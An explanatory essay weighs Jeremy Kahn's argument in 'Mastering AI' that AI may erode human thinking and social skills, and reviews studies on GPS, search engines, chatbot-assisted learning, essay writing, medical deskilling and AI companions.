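# Jeremy Kahn's argument in "Mastering AI" that AI may erode human thinking and skills

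## What does Kahn say AI may do to our minds, and why?

Jeremy Kahn's *Mastering AI* (2024) is a general reader's guide to artificial intelligence and its likely effects on work, education, art, war and democracy. Kahn is the AI editor of *Fortune* magazine and has reported on the field since 2016. He expects AI to raise productivity, give every student a personal tutor and help scientists find new medicines. Publishers Weekly's review credited him with a balance between "bullishness and caution".

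Kahn thinks "the threat AI poses to our minds and the way we think" gets much less attention than it deserves, and his introduction puts it first among the neglected risks. In a newsletter for publication day, *AI could deliver us a superpowered future* (2024), he wrote that the abilities at stake are memory, critical thinking, writing and the social skills people need to form relationships.

### The argument

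Kahn explains his reasoning in *5 Dramatic Predictions for AI's Impact on Our Future*, his summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club. He starts with "intellectual technology", a term from the sociologist Daniel Bell and the anthropologist Jack Goody for a tool that produces or spreads knowledge. Kahn says such tools change how their users think as well as what they do, and he calls AI "the ultimate intellectual technology".

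Kahn also relies on the premise that neural pathways grow stronger with frequent use and wither with neglect. People who hand a mental task to an outside aid, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, exercise the pathways behind that task less. AI can take on more of this work than earlier tools could. Kahn writes that older software followed rote steps written by people, while AI extends to reasoning, invention and expression. So he expects the abilities people stop using to fade, their critical thinking to dull, and users to slide into accepting whatever short answer AI gives them.

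Kahn worries in particular about people using chatbots to write, because he believes people do much of their thinking as they write. Someone who has a chatbot turn a few bullet points into an essay or a strategy document may skip that thinking. "Writing and thinking are not separable activities," he said at the book's launch, which Brady and Gordon (2024) covered in *Outsourcing our writing to ChatGPT may diminish our critical thinking*.

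Kahn says in the introduction that AI will enfeeble people "if we make the wrong choices", but he thinks better design and better habits can prevent it.

The premise about neural pathways is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how long a skill must go unused before it fades, or whether occasional practice preserves it. Someone who follows a phone's directions to a new restaurant still finds the way back from the restroom unaided, and that may be enough practice to maintain their navigation skills. General findings from neuroscience won't answer these questions, so the argument depends heavily on the research into earlier tools that Kahn cites.

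### Three different harms

Kahn's summary moves quickly between three harms that need separate evidence. When he warns that people will accept a chatbot's answers, he is describing worse judgement while they use the tool. A well-known form is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion despite other evidence that it is wrong. When he writes that skills will "atrophy", he means deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they no longer practise it. He also writes that people who rely on problem-solving software "never develop" good strategies. This is never-skilling, in which beginners fail to acquire an ability because the tool did the work that would have taught it.

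Researchers detect automation bias by looking at the decisions people make while using the tool. To detect deskilling or never-skilling, they look at how well people perform once they no longer have it, and for deskilling they also need to know that people had the skill to begin with. An accountant with twenty years' experience and a first-year trainee could use the same chatbot in the same way, and only the trainee might be worse off. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'*, which is mostly sceptical of the alarm, warns that inexperienced workers are more likely than their seniors to use language models in place of learning the foundations of the job.

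### Satellite navigation

Kahn writes that people who navigate by GPS pay far less attention to their surroundings, and there is good evidence for this. Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups walk six routes, one group with GPS, one with maps, and one with no aid after an experimenter had first guided them along the way. The GPS users then estimated directions and drew the routes less accurately than the guided group. The experiment tested how much people learn about a route while a device leads them along it. It is harder to establish whether GPS makes them worse navigators in general.

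Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, studied 50 adults aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed questions and tested everyone in two virtual mazes without GPS. Players could solve the mazes by memorising turns or by learning where things lay in relation to landmarks, a strategy that depends on the hippocampus, a brain region. People with more GPS hours relied less on the landmark strategy, noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps afterwards. The correlations were small, between about −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS hours accounted for roughly 4 to 7 percent of the differences between people. Dahmani and Bohbot found no reliable link on several other measures, including how fast people learned the mazes.

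Thirteen of the drivers came back about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures, with correlations of −0.68 for one of the maze trials and −0.52 for map drawing. These correlations are large, but the group was tiny, and the maze correlation shrank to −0.15 when the researchers combined that trial with its companion. They caution against strong conclusions.

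The link between GPS use and poor navigation could also arise because poor navigators use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot think this unlikely, because heavy users rated their sense of direction no lower than light users did. But in this sample the self-ratings mostly didn't track ability. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but then did worse on the test. Weak navigators who didn't know they were weak could therefore have produced the same pattern.

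*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that older drivers who depended more on GPS rated their own sense of direction lower but showed no measurable impairment in navigating. The researchers suggest that these people may have formed their spatial skills before GPS became common. If so, the risk is more that young people will never develop these skills than that older people will lose them, though that remains a guess.

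Kahn goes further and claims that younger people who grew up without needing maps have "far worse navigational skills than older adults". The largest body of data suggests the opposite. It comes from Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game built by researchers in which players study a map, then steer a boat to checkpoints. The dataset in *Cultural determinants of the gap between self-estimated navigation ability and wayfinding performance* covers more than 4.3 million players between 2016 and 2019. The game's developers report in *How the environment shapes our ability to navigate* that navigation ability in the game declines linearly with age.

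That doesn't rule out harm from GPS. Ageing itself impairs navigation, and younger players may be better with a touchscreen, so the decline with age could mask a generational loss. *Vestibulo-spatial navigation* gives Kahn some support. It reports that sense of direction did not appear to decay in elderly people, and suggests the likely explanation is that they use GPS less than the young. Kahn needs a comparison between today's 25-year-olds and those of 1990, which a game with data from 2016 onward can't provide. Still, the best available evidence contradicts his claim as he words it.

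He also overstates the evidence when he writes that studies have "consistently shown" that relying on software can rewire the brain. Dahmani and Bohbot did not scan anyone's brain in this study; they inferred the role of the hippocampus from earlier imaging work with the same mazes. In *How is GPS used?* (2024), Topete, He and colleagues still found little research on how using GPS relates to navigating without it.

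### Search engines

Kahn next claims that people remember less when they look things up on Google. The best-known evidence is a 2011 paper in the journal *Science* by the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. In some of its four experiments, as Harvard Magazine describes in *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*, people typed out trivia such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. People who expected future access to the information recalled less of it, but they were better at remembering where to find it.

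In another of the experiments, people answered hard or easy trivia questions and then named the colour of words on a screen. They were slower on words like "Google" after hard questions, as if the questions had made them think of the internet. But when Camerer and colleagues repeated the test in 2018 with 234 people, compared with 46 in the original, they found no significant effect. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an atlas of replications, gives a p-value of 0.45 for the pooled data, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

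Sparrow objected that the replicators had shown words more than once, changed the accompanying memory task, and used outdated computer terms. Hesselmann (2020) redesigned the experiment to address these objections in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*. Hesselmann tested 117 people, then excluded the oldest to match the original study's student sample, which left 89 for analysis. The data were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

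Neither replication repeated the saved-or-erased experiments, which matter more to Kahn and have a more mixed record. The Hechinger Report describes a meeting at which many psychologists said they had failed to reproduce the result, followed by later successes by researchers who had adjusted the design. In one later pair of experiments, the effect appeared only when a practice round had shown people that the computer really did save their work. It's hard to call that a defect of memory, since people were choosing not to memorise what they could rely on the computer to save.

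Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and found a moderate average effect. Individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 on a scale where 0.8 counts as large. Gong and Yang left out unpublished work, and null results often go unpublished. They also combined tests of recall with measures of brain activity and of people's confidence in their own intelligence, so the average is a poor measure of how much people forgot.

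Even if the original finding holds, it concerns which facts people bother to store, which is cognitive offloading. The experiments did not demonstrate deskilling, since nobody in them showed a weaker capacity to remember when they tried. A commentator for the British Psychological Society also noted that the study did not involve the internet at all, and that writing the trivia in a notebook or telling it to a friend might have had the same result.

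### Software that helps too much

Kahn's most useful source is the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen. In *The Over-Assisting Interface* (2004), van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf asked 30 people to solve a computer puzzle nine times. Players had to move blue and yellow balls between boxes, using a dish that held at most three. Blue balls could never outnumber yellow ones anywhere that held both colors. Half the players had a guided interface, which greyed out the buttons for illegal moves. The other half could press any button, but got an error message when they broke a rule. Neither interface showed the solution.

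After about four rounds, everyone in both groups could finish in the minimum of 11 steps. But when the researchers asked afterwards what the central rule was, all of the unguided players knew it and only 60 percent of the guided ones did.

Eight months later, seven people from each group came back. On the old puzzle, the guided players took an average of 778 seconds to reach their first solution and the unguided players took 432, but after that the two groups were level again. On a new version, with missionaries and cannibals in place of balls, the unguided group solved an average of 4.1 puzzles and the guided group 1.4. Fourteen people is a very small sample, and the difference in solving times is statistically significant only on the more lenient one-sided test.

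The main result did hold up when the team repeated the exercise with 32 students in *The role of interface style in planning during problem solving*. Guided and unguided players were equally quick and accurate, but the unguided ones scored 1.95 out of 3 on the rules and the guided ones 1.0. The researchers also told half of each group to plan carefully, which reduced wasted moves among unguided players but had no effect on guided ones. In *The questionable impact of an assisting interface on performance in transfer situations*, van Nimwegen and van Oostendorp (2009) switched people from one interface to the other partway through. Those who trained with guidance and then did a new task without it performed worst.

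This is the closest of Kahn's examples to what he fears, and it shows never-skilling, since no player knew the puzzle beforehand. His summary of it is still too strong, because guided players did develop an effective strategy and solved the puzzle well. They had missed why the strategy worked, which hurt them only when time passed or the task changed. It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. A greyed-out button prevents a mistake, while a chatbot can give the entire answer, which might teach even less. But users can also ask a chatbot to explain the rule.

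### Haven't people always said this?

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. Print, television and pocket calculators also raised fears, but people did not get noticeably stupider, so why should AI be different?

Kahn writes in the introduction that he was struck by how many of the worries about AI had also been raised about the printing press, television and the internet. He adds that the ways those inventions left people unchanged may be more instructive than the ways they changed them. On social isolation and distrust of the media, he sees AI as differing from earlier technologies only in degree.

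Philosophy could supply a stronger objection. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind includes the tools it thinks with, and Clark sees people as hybrids of brain and equipment. On this view, as Transformer explains it, relying on a map app has no inherent downside as long as the directions are always available and rarely wrong. Doing poorly without the app would then be no more alarming than poor eyesight in someone who owns glasses. That seems right for appointments and phone numbers but is less convincing for ideas. *The Dark Side Of Usability* (2011), a designer's post on the blog Usability Post, explains the difference well: there is no point in memorising a calendar, but a person who has fully absorbed an idea can develop it and connect it with everything else they know. People also need some skill of their own to notice when the tool is wrong.

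Kahn gives three reasons for thinking AI differs from earlier technologies. One is its generality. He compares it to writing, metal smelting or electricity rather than to the telephone. On its own, this comparison weakens his case, because writing is the standard example of a technology whose feared harms mostly didn't happen. The comparison helps him only if he adds a point his introduction doesn't make, that a tool able to do most kinds of mental work leaves people fewer skills to move on to. The calculator, by contrast, took over arithmetic but left people free to practise algebra.

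Kahn also points to the speed of AI's adoption. He says ChatGPT reached 100 million users within a month, while Facebook took almost four and a half years, and he argues that this pace leaves people less time to adapt. That is a reason to act early if the harm is real, but it doesn't show whether it is.

His remaining reason is that AI challenges human intelligence itself. Part of this is about pride, since people thought of themselves as the cleverest animal, though never the strongest. Hurt pride doesn't erode anyone's skills, but Kahn makes a better argument in the same passage when he says that earlier computers carried out procedures people had devised. Someone with a calculator still had to decide what to calculate and what the answer meant, and a chatbot can take over those decisions too. Transformer's sceptical article treats this as the one new concern, because language models let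 people offload critical thinking altogether.

Kahn has a limited answer to the historical objection. If AI can now do the part of the work that users always had to do themselves, then the fact that earlier feared technologies turned out to be harmless is weak evidence that AI will be too. But this difference also weakens his own examples, because GPS, Google and a greyed-out button never did that part of the work either. The case for harm therefore has to rest on evidence from people who use chatbots.

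## Does using a chatbot weaken memory, critical thinking and writing?

Kahn explained two claims about chatbots on *Me, Myself, and AI*, a podcast from MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG. One is that a chatbot gives a fluent, plausible answer, but nothing in its design prompts people to ask where the information came from. Google drew similar complaints, but its search results are links, and anyone who wants more than a few lines has to click on one.

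Kahn also claims that writing and thinking can't be separated. On the podcast, he said this is because people often find the holes in an argument only when they write it out at length. He compared giving a chatbot a few bullet points to using PowerPoint, which Jeff Bezos banned from presentations at Amazon because he worried that bullet points led to sloppy thinking. Brady and Gordon quote Kahn as saying at the book's launch that people who lose their writing ability also lose some of their thinking ability.

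The Amazon example supports only part of Kahn's argument. It suggests that a plan nobody wrote out in full may be badly thought through. Chatbots make that problem worse, because full prose is no longer proof that anyone thought the plan through. But only testing people without the chatbot can show whether using it has made them worse at planning.

### Mathematics practice

The best-known trial of this kind took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on set problems and took an exam without books or laptops.

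Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, but GPT Tutor was also given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer.

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 percent. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17 percent below the control group, while the GPT Tutor students did not differ significantly from it. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the control group averaged only 32 out of 100 in the exam, so the 17 percent gap was about 5 points.

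This is mostly never-skilling, since the students were still learning the material. The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial doesn't show how long the gap lasted. Practice scores also counted towards students' grades, which gave them a good reason to ask for answers.

The GPT Base students didn't realise that they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor students thought they had done better in the exam than they had. This gives reason to doubt that people will notice the harm and adjust. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, adds to that doubt because people's scores while using AI consistently overstated how well they did alone afterwards.

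### Wrong answers

The Turkish trial also partly supports Kahn's claim about sources. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", the students' most common message, it was right only 51 percent of the time. They then estimated how its error rate on each problem affected students' practice scores. Their estimates imply that, compared with having only a textbook, using GPT Base raised scores by about 36 points out of 100 on a problem it always got right, but lowered them by about 9 points on a problem where its reasoning was always wrong. Many students must have copied answers without checking them.

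Automation bias had little measurable effect on the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that scores fell mainly because students had skipped the work, not because the chatbot had misled them.

Professionals can also rely too much on chatbots. In a trial with 758 BCG consultants, those who used ChatGPT did better on creative tasks such as devising a marketing campaign but worse on a business strategy problem. Shervin Khodabandeh, a BCG partner, told Kahn that people had relied too much on a tool that didn't work for the problem. He took this as evidence that AI "will take critical thinking away". But the consultants made these errors while using ChatGPT, and they may be as good at strategy as before when they work without it.

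Neither trial compared answers with links to answers without them, so neither tested Kahn's contrast between chatbots and Google. His description of chatbot design is also out of date, because many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find. Those links help only if people open them.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether a single short session with a chatbot affects how adults work without it. They recruited 354 people online to solve 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which already had the solutions and would give one to anyone who typed "answer?". They removed it without warning before the last three problems. On those three, the people who had used AI solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11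 percent.

The researchers point out a flaw in this experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. Weak participants in the control group failed that test, but those with AI could pass it by copying the AI's answers.

In a second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, with 71 percent for the AI group and 77 percent for the control group, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, with 201 people and SAT reading questions, the gap was larger, with 76 percent for the AI group and 89 percent for the control group, and the AI group skipped more questions.

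How people used the chatbot seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the gap, although the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test.

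This probably happened because the control group had warmed up on a dozen problems while the AI group hadn't, and because people who had just lost an effortless source of answers didn't feel like trying, especially as their pay didn't depend on being right. It would be a mistake to call this deskilling, since adults don't forget fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and say they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

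Not every short experiment has found harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which adults who had used AI did no worse once they no longer had it, and those with less education did slightly better. That test, too, came immediately after the task.

### Does the loss last?

The best evidence on this is *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), which analysed ten years of data from ordinary students using ALEKS, a mathematics platform run by McGraw Hill, where several of the researchers work. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things around on a plot.

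In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 percent among high-school students and didn't change among fifth-graders. There was no such relative drop when college students took supervised placement tests.

College students also seem to have retained less. On supervised test questions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If 60 percent of students used to get a question right, about 53 percent would now. The estimate is imprecise, since it relies on 6,698 answers and the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent.

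Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't see which students used AI, so they had to infer it from the pattern of results. Students using chatbots whenever nobody is watching would explain both why word problems became harder for recent students and why the odds of a correct answer on unsupervised tests rose by 85 percent. Weaker reading, for example, could explain the first result but not the second.

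*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance exams. The researchers didn't assign AI at random, so students who took it up may have differed in other ways.

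Both studies suggest that students who use chatbots to get through their homework can go months or years without learning the skills it was meant to teach, which is called never-skilling. They don't show that students lost anything they had already learned.

### Essays

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the most debated study of writing, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. Fifteen of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't quote their own essay correctly, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups, according to a passage of the paper quoted in *Seriously?*, a critical blog post.

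According to the same post, the ChatGPT group's most common request by far was for the chatbot to write the essay. People can hardly be expected to quote something they didn't write. The result illustrates how little people remember of an essay they delegate, but it doesn't show that anyone's memory got worse.

Only the fourth session could reveal a lasting effect. Eighteen participants came back and switched conditions, so that former ChatGPT users wrote without help. Their brain connectivity was reduced in some frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as under-engagement. But they were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the people who started without tools had already done so three times.

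In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the original study needed about 159 participants. They also found that the study contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session, and that it doesn't clearly explain how it corrected for up to 1,000 statistical tests. Weaker brain connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. Kosmyna herself says in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad.

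Stanković and colleagues object that people who used a search engine quoted their own essays as well as people who used no tools, which counts against the theory that any outside help causes harm. But this result fits Kahn's view that search engines leave people more involved than chatbots do.

A larger and better-designed experiment found the opposite of what Kahn would predict. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write a 500-word essay on it. Only some were allowed to use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, taken without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it averaged 63.5 percent and the others 56.3 percent. A week later the averages were 53.9 and 50.0 percent. Everyone also wrote a new essay that day without help,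 and graders gave somewhat higher marks to those who had been allowed AI the week before.

Those students spent a smaller share of their time writing and more reading and searching, and they still learned more. Most of them used ChatGPT to explain things. Contractor and Reyes classed 61 percent of the AI users as working with it and only 9 percent as just having it do the work. The students in that smaller group handed in better essays on the first day but had lost their advantage a week later. Kahn would expect this, but the group probably contained only about seven students.

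The students also knew that their main task was to learn the topic and that they would be tested. People with a report due by five o'clock have less reason to ask a chatbot for explanations.

Both essay studies measured what people took away from writing a particular essay. Kahn's larger claim, that people who stop writing will gradually lose the ability to reason, would take much longer to test. Kosmyna and colleagues' study ran for four months, but three essays with ChatGPT are too few to erode anyone's writing.

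A little evidence comes from people who draft for a living. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see what was good about a draft they hadn't written.

### Skills at work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, an unfamiliar software library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. On a 27-point quiz immediately afterwards, the programmers with AI scored about 4 points lower than those without it. They also hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

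The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. This is never-skilling in people already competent at their jobs, and it affects the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. The 12 who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged below 40 percent on the quiz. Another 12, who asked it for explanations or about concepts, averaged 65 percent or more. Two of these, who let the AI write the code first and then questioned it until they understood, averaged 86 percent. Two people are too few to settle anything, but their scores suggest that people can let AI write a draft and still do the reasoning themselves.

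The overall loss in this experiment may be unusually large. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of coding studies in which generative AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on what they learned.

The main evidence of deskilling in experts comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at several centres that had introduced AI to spot polyps. According to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of the field, the study compared 795 colonoscopies done before the AI was introduced with 648 done afterwards, all without its help. After months of working with AI, the doctors found fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they worked without it.

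These doctors clearly had the skill to begin with, so this result is much closer to Kahn's fear of atrophy than the classroom studies are. But the researchers compared two periods and didn't assign AI at random. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same time. It also doesn't show whether the doctors would recover after a few weeks without AI. The tool marked suspicious spots in images, so the result is about visual attention and is weak evidence about reasoning or writing.

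The evidence from customer-support agents is more encouraging. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents as their company introduced an AI assistant, which raised the number of issues they resolved by an average of 15 percent. When the system went down, the agents kept some of their gains. Outages make a good test because the agents didn't choose when to work without help. They seem to have learned from the assistant, since otherwise their performance should have dropped back to where it started. Perhaps they began to remember the good suggestions they read all day. A doctor who sees a box appear around a polyp, by contrast, gets the answer without any explanation of how to find the next one.

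## Does talking to chatbots weaken empathy and social skills?

Kahn thinks AI could damage emotional intelligence as well as intellect, and he makes two claims about this. One is that people who get used to talking to chatbots may lose the skills that human relationships require. A chatbot "has no needs, makes no real demands, rarely challenges us, and tolerates abuse", he writes in his summary of the book.

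Kahn's other warning, in the introduction, is that the rush for efficiency could push empathy out of the central place it should have in people's decisions. This could happen even if nobody's social skills got worse, for example if a welfare office let software decide claims while its staff remained as kind as before.

### Weizenbaum and Eliza

In his first chapter, Kahn finds the worry about decisions in the work of Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT engineer who built the first chatbot, Eliza, in 1966. Eliza imitated a psychoanalyst. It matched what people typed to scripted replies, and when it had no clear match, it turned their words into a question or gave a vague reply like "Go on." Many students were convinced they were talking to a human therapist. Weizenbaum's secretary asked for time with Eliza and then asked him to leave the room.

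Weizenbaum found this depressing. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who had worked with him on the idea, thought a chatbot was worthwhile if patients found it helpful. Weizenbaum came to believe that computers could never truly empathise, because they have no lived experience. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that some work should be closed to computers even if they learned to do it as well as people. This included decisions with irreversible consequences and any role that calls for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". He also feared that people would use software too complex to understand as an excuse to avoid accountability.

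Kahn thinks most of these criticisms still hold. He defines empathy as one person's understanding of another, based on lived experience, so by his definition software can't have it, however well it performs. His claim is therefore mainly a view about how people ought to be treated, which no experiment could refute.

But Weizenbaum also held that no two people share the same lived experience, so language can't fully convey meaning even between them. This weakens the argument, because a judge who has never been poor may also misunderstand a poor defendant. If human empathy is that patchy, accountability seems a better reason to keep people in charge, since a defendant can at least argue with a judge and appeal.

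### Replika and Alexa

Kahn's claim about users is easier to test. His main examples involve AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends, confidants or romantic partners. On the podcast Pioneers of AI in 2024, he talked about Replika, a service that lets people create chatbots with different personalities. Many users had created romantic or erotic partners. When Replika turned off erotic role play, Kahn said, these users felt "bereft", as if a lover had died. He worries that people will prefer such relationships to human ones because they are much easier. For example, a user can always reset a chatbot that acts annoyed.

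The users' distress is good evidence that people become attached to chatbots, but it doesn't show that these users had become worse at dealing with people. Someone who grieves for a chatbot might still have good social skills, and Kahn doesn't say what these users' friendships were like before they joined Replika.

His other example is closer to a change in social behaviour. On the MIT Sloan Management Review podcast, he described studies in which men left alone with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, quickly became abusive and misogynistic when they didn't realise they were being recorded. Kahn said later studies found that some of these men went on to speak to real people the same way.

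He gave no authors, titles or dates for these studies, and their value depends on what the researchers compared. Men who insult Alexa may have already insulted women before they used it, in which case Alexa changed nothing. To show that the habit carries over, researchers would need to randomly assign some men to use the assistant and then compare how the two groups treat people. Even a clear result would show a bad habit rather than a lost skill, since a rude man usually knows how to be polite.

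### What the studies measure

Most research on AI companions examines loneliness, the feeling of being isolated, which people can have even when they see plenty of others. Some studies also measure dependence, meaning that people feel they need the chatbot or are upset when they can't use it. Loneliness and dependence don't necessarily reflect social skill, which includes abilities such as noticing that a friend is upset or settling an argument. For example, a charming person may be very lonely after moving to a new city, and someone with few social skills may be content alone.

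None of the trials and surveys below tested how well people deal with others before and after a long period of chatbot use, so they can't show whether chatbots weaken those skills. They still bear on Kahn's argument because some of them recorded how much time people spent with each other, which is when people practise their social skills.

### Chatbots compared with people

In the same 2024 interview, Kahn said studies had found some benefit from AI companions for people with nobody to talk to. But he said the studies had compared having an AI companion only with having nothing, not with having human friends.

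Researchers at the University of British Columbia have since made such a comparison, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Others chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

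Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot, Sam, improved students' mood after each chat but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Students who had texted a person were also the most likely to continue after the study ended.

The messages partly support Kahn's point that a chatbot has no needs. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the research, suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can give support as well as receive it. If so, people who talk mostly to chatbots get less practice at giving support. Two weeks of texting is too short to show whether they become worse at it.

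The human partners were strangers, so the trial didn't compare Sam with an established friendship. Kahn also worried that people who already have friends would stop working at those friendships once they had a companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It describes a three-week experiment in which people either chatted with Replika or played word games. This appears to be the 183-person trial summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

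The one sign of an influence on human relationships was that participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported a larger effect on their dealings with other people. But these were their own impressions, and people who think of a chatbot as a friend may be more inclined to believe it has changed them.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use. After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so something else, such as the holidays, could have caused both changes.

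People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. This result fits Kahn's warning best, but participants chose how long to chat, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. Although Fang and colleagues took account of how lonely people were at the start, someone who went through a break-up in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

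The researchers did randomly assign the type of conversation and whether people used text or voice, and those results fit Kahn's argument less well. They gave one group a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, which made ChatGPT more like a companion. That group became slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, but less dependent on it.

Kahn suggested that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model used in this trial, to resemble Samantha, the AI that a man falls in love with in the film *Her*. Fang and colleagues gave some participants a version with a warm, expressive voice. For the same amount of use, these participants were less dependent than those who typed, though the difference disappeared among heavy users. A more human voice alone doesn't seem to make people dependent.

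All these effects were small. Participants averaged just over five minutes of use a day, and 72 percent had never used a companion chatbot. The trial therefore provides little evidence about someone who spends every evening with a Replika partner.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead paid people to give up AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to stop for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

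The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely than the control group. Their mood and general well-being didn't change significantly.

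This result is surprising because few participants used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most common use for 84 percent of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only about 3 percent of conversation topics. Zhao and colleagues think that people who take everyday questions to AI miss small chances for contact with other people. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. But only about 8 percent mentioned turning to people in this way, so missed contact may explain only part of the effect.

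The result needs some caution because participants knew whether they had given up AI and reported their own loneliness and social contact. People who stopped for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, while those who stopped for a day could earn less than $6. The dropout rate was 26 percent in the one-day group and 14 percent in the two-week group, but Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for the dropouts.

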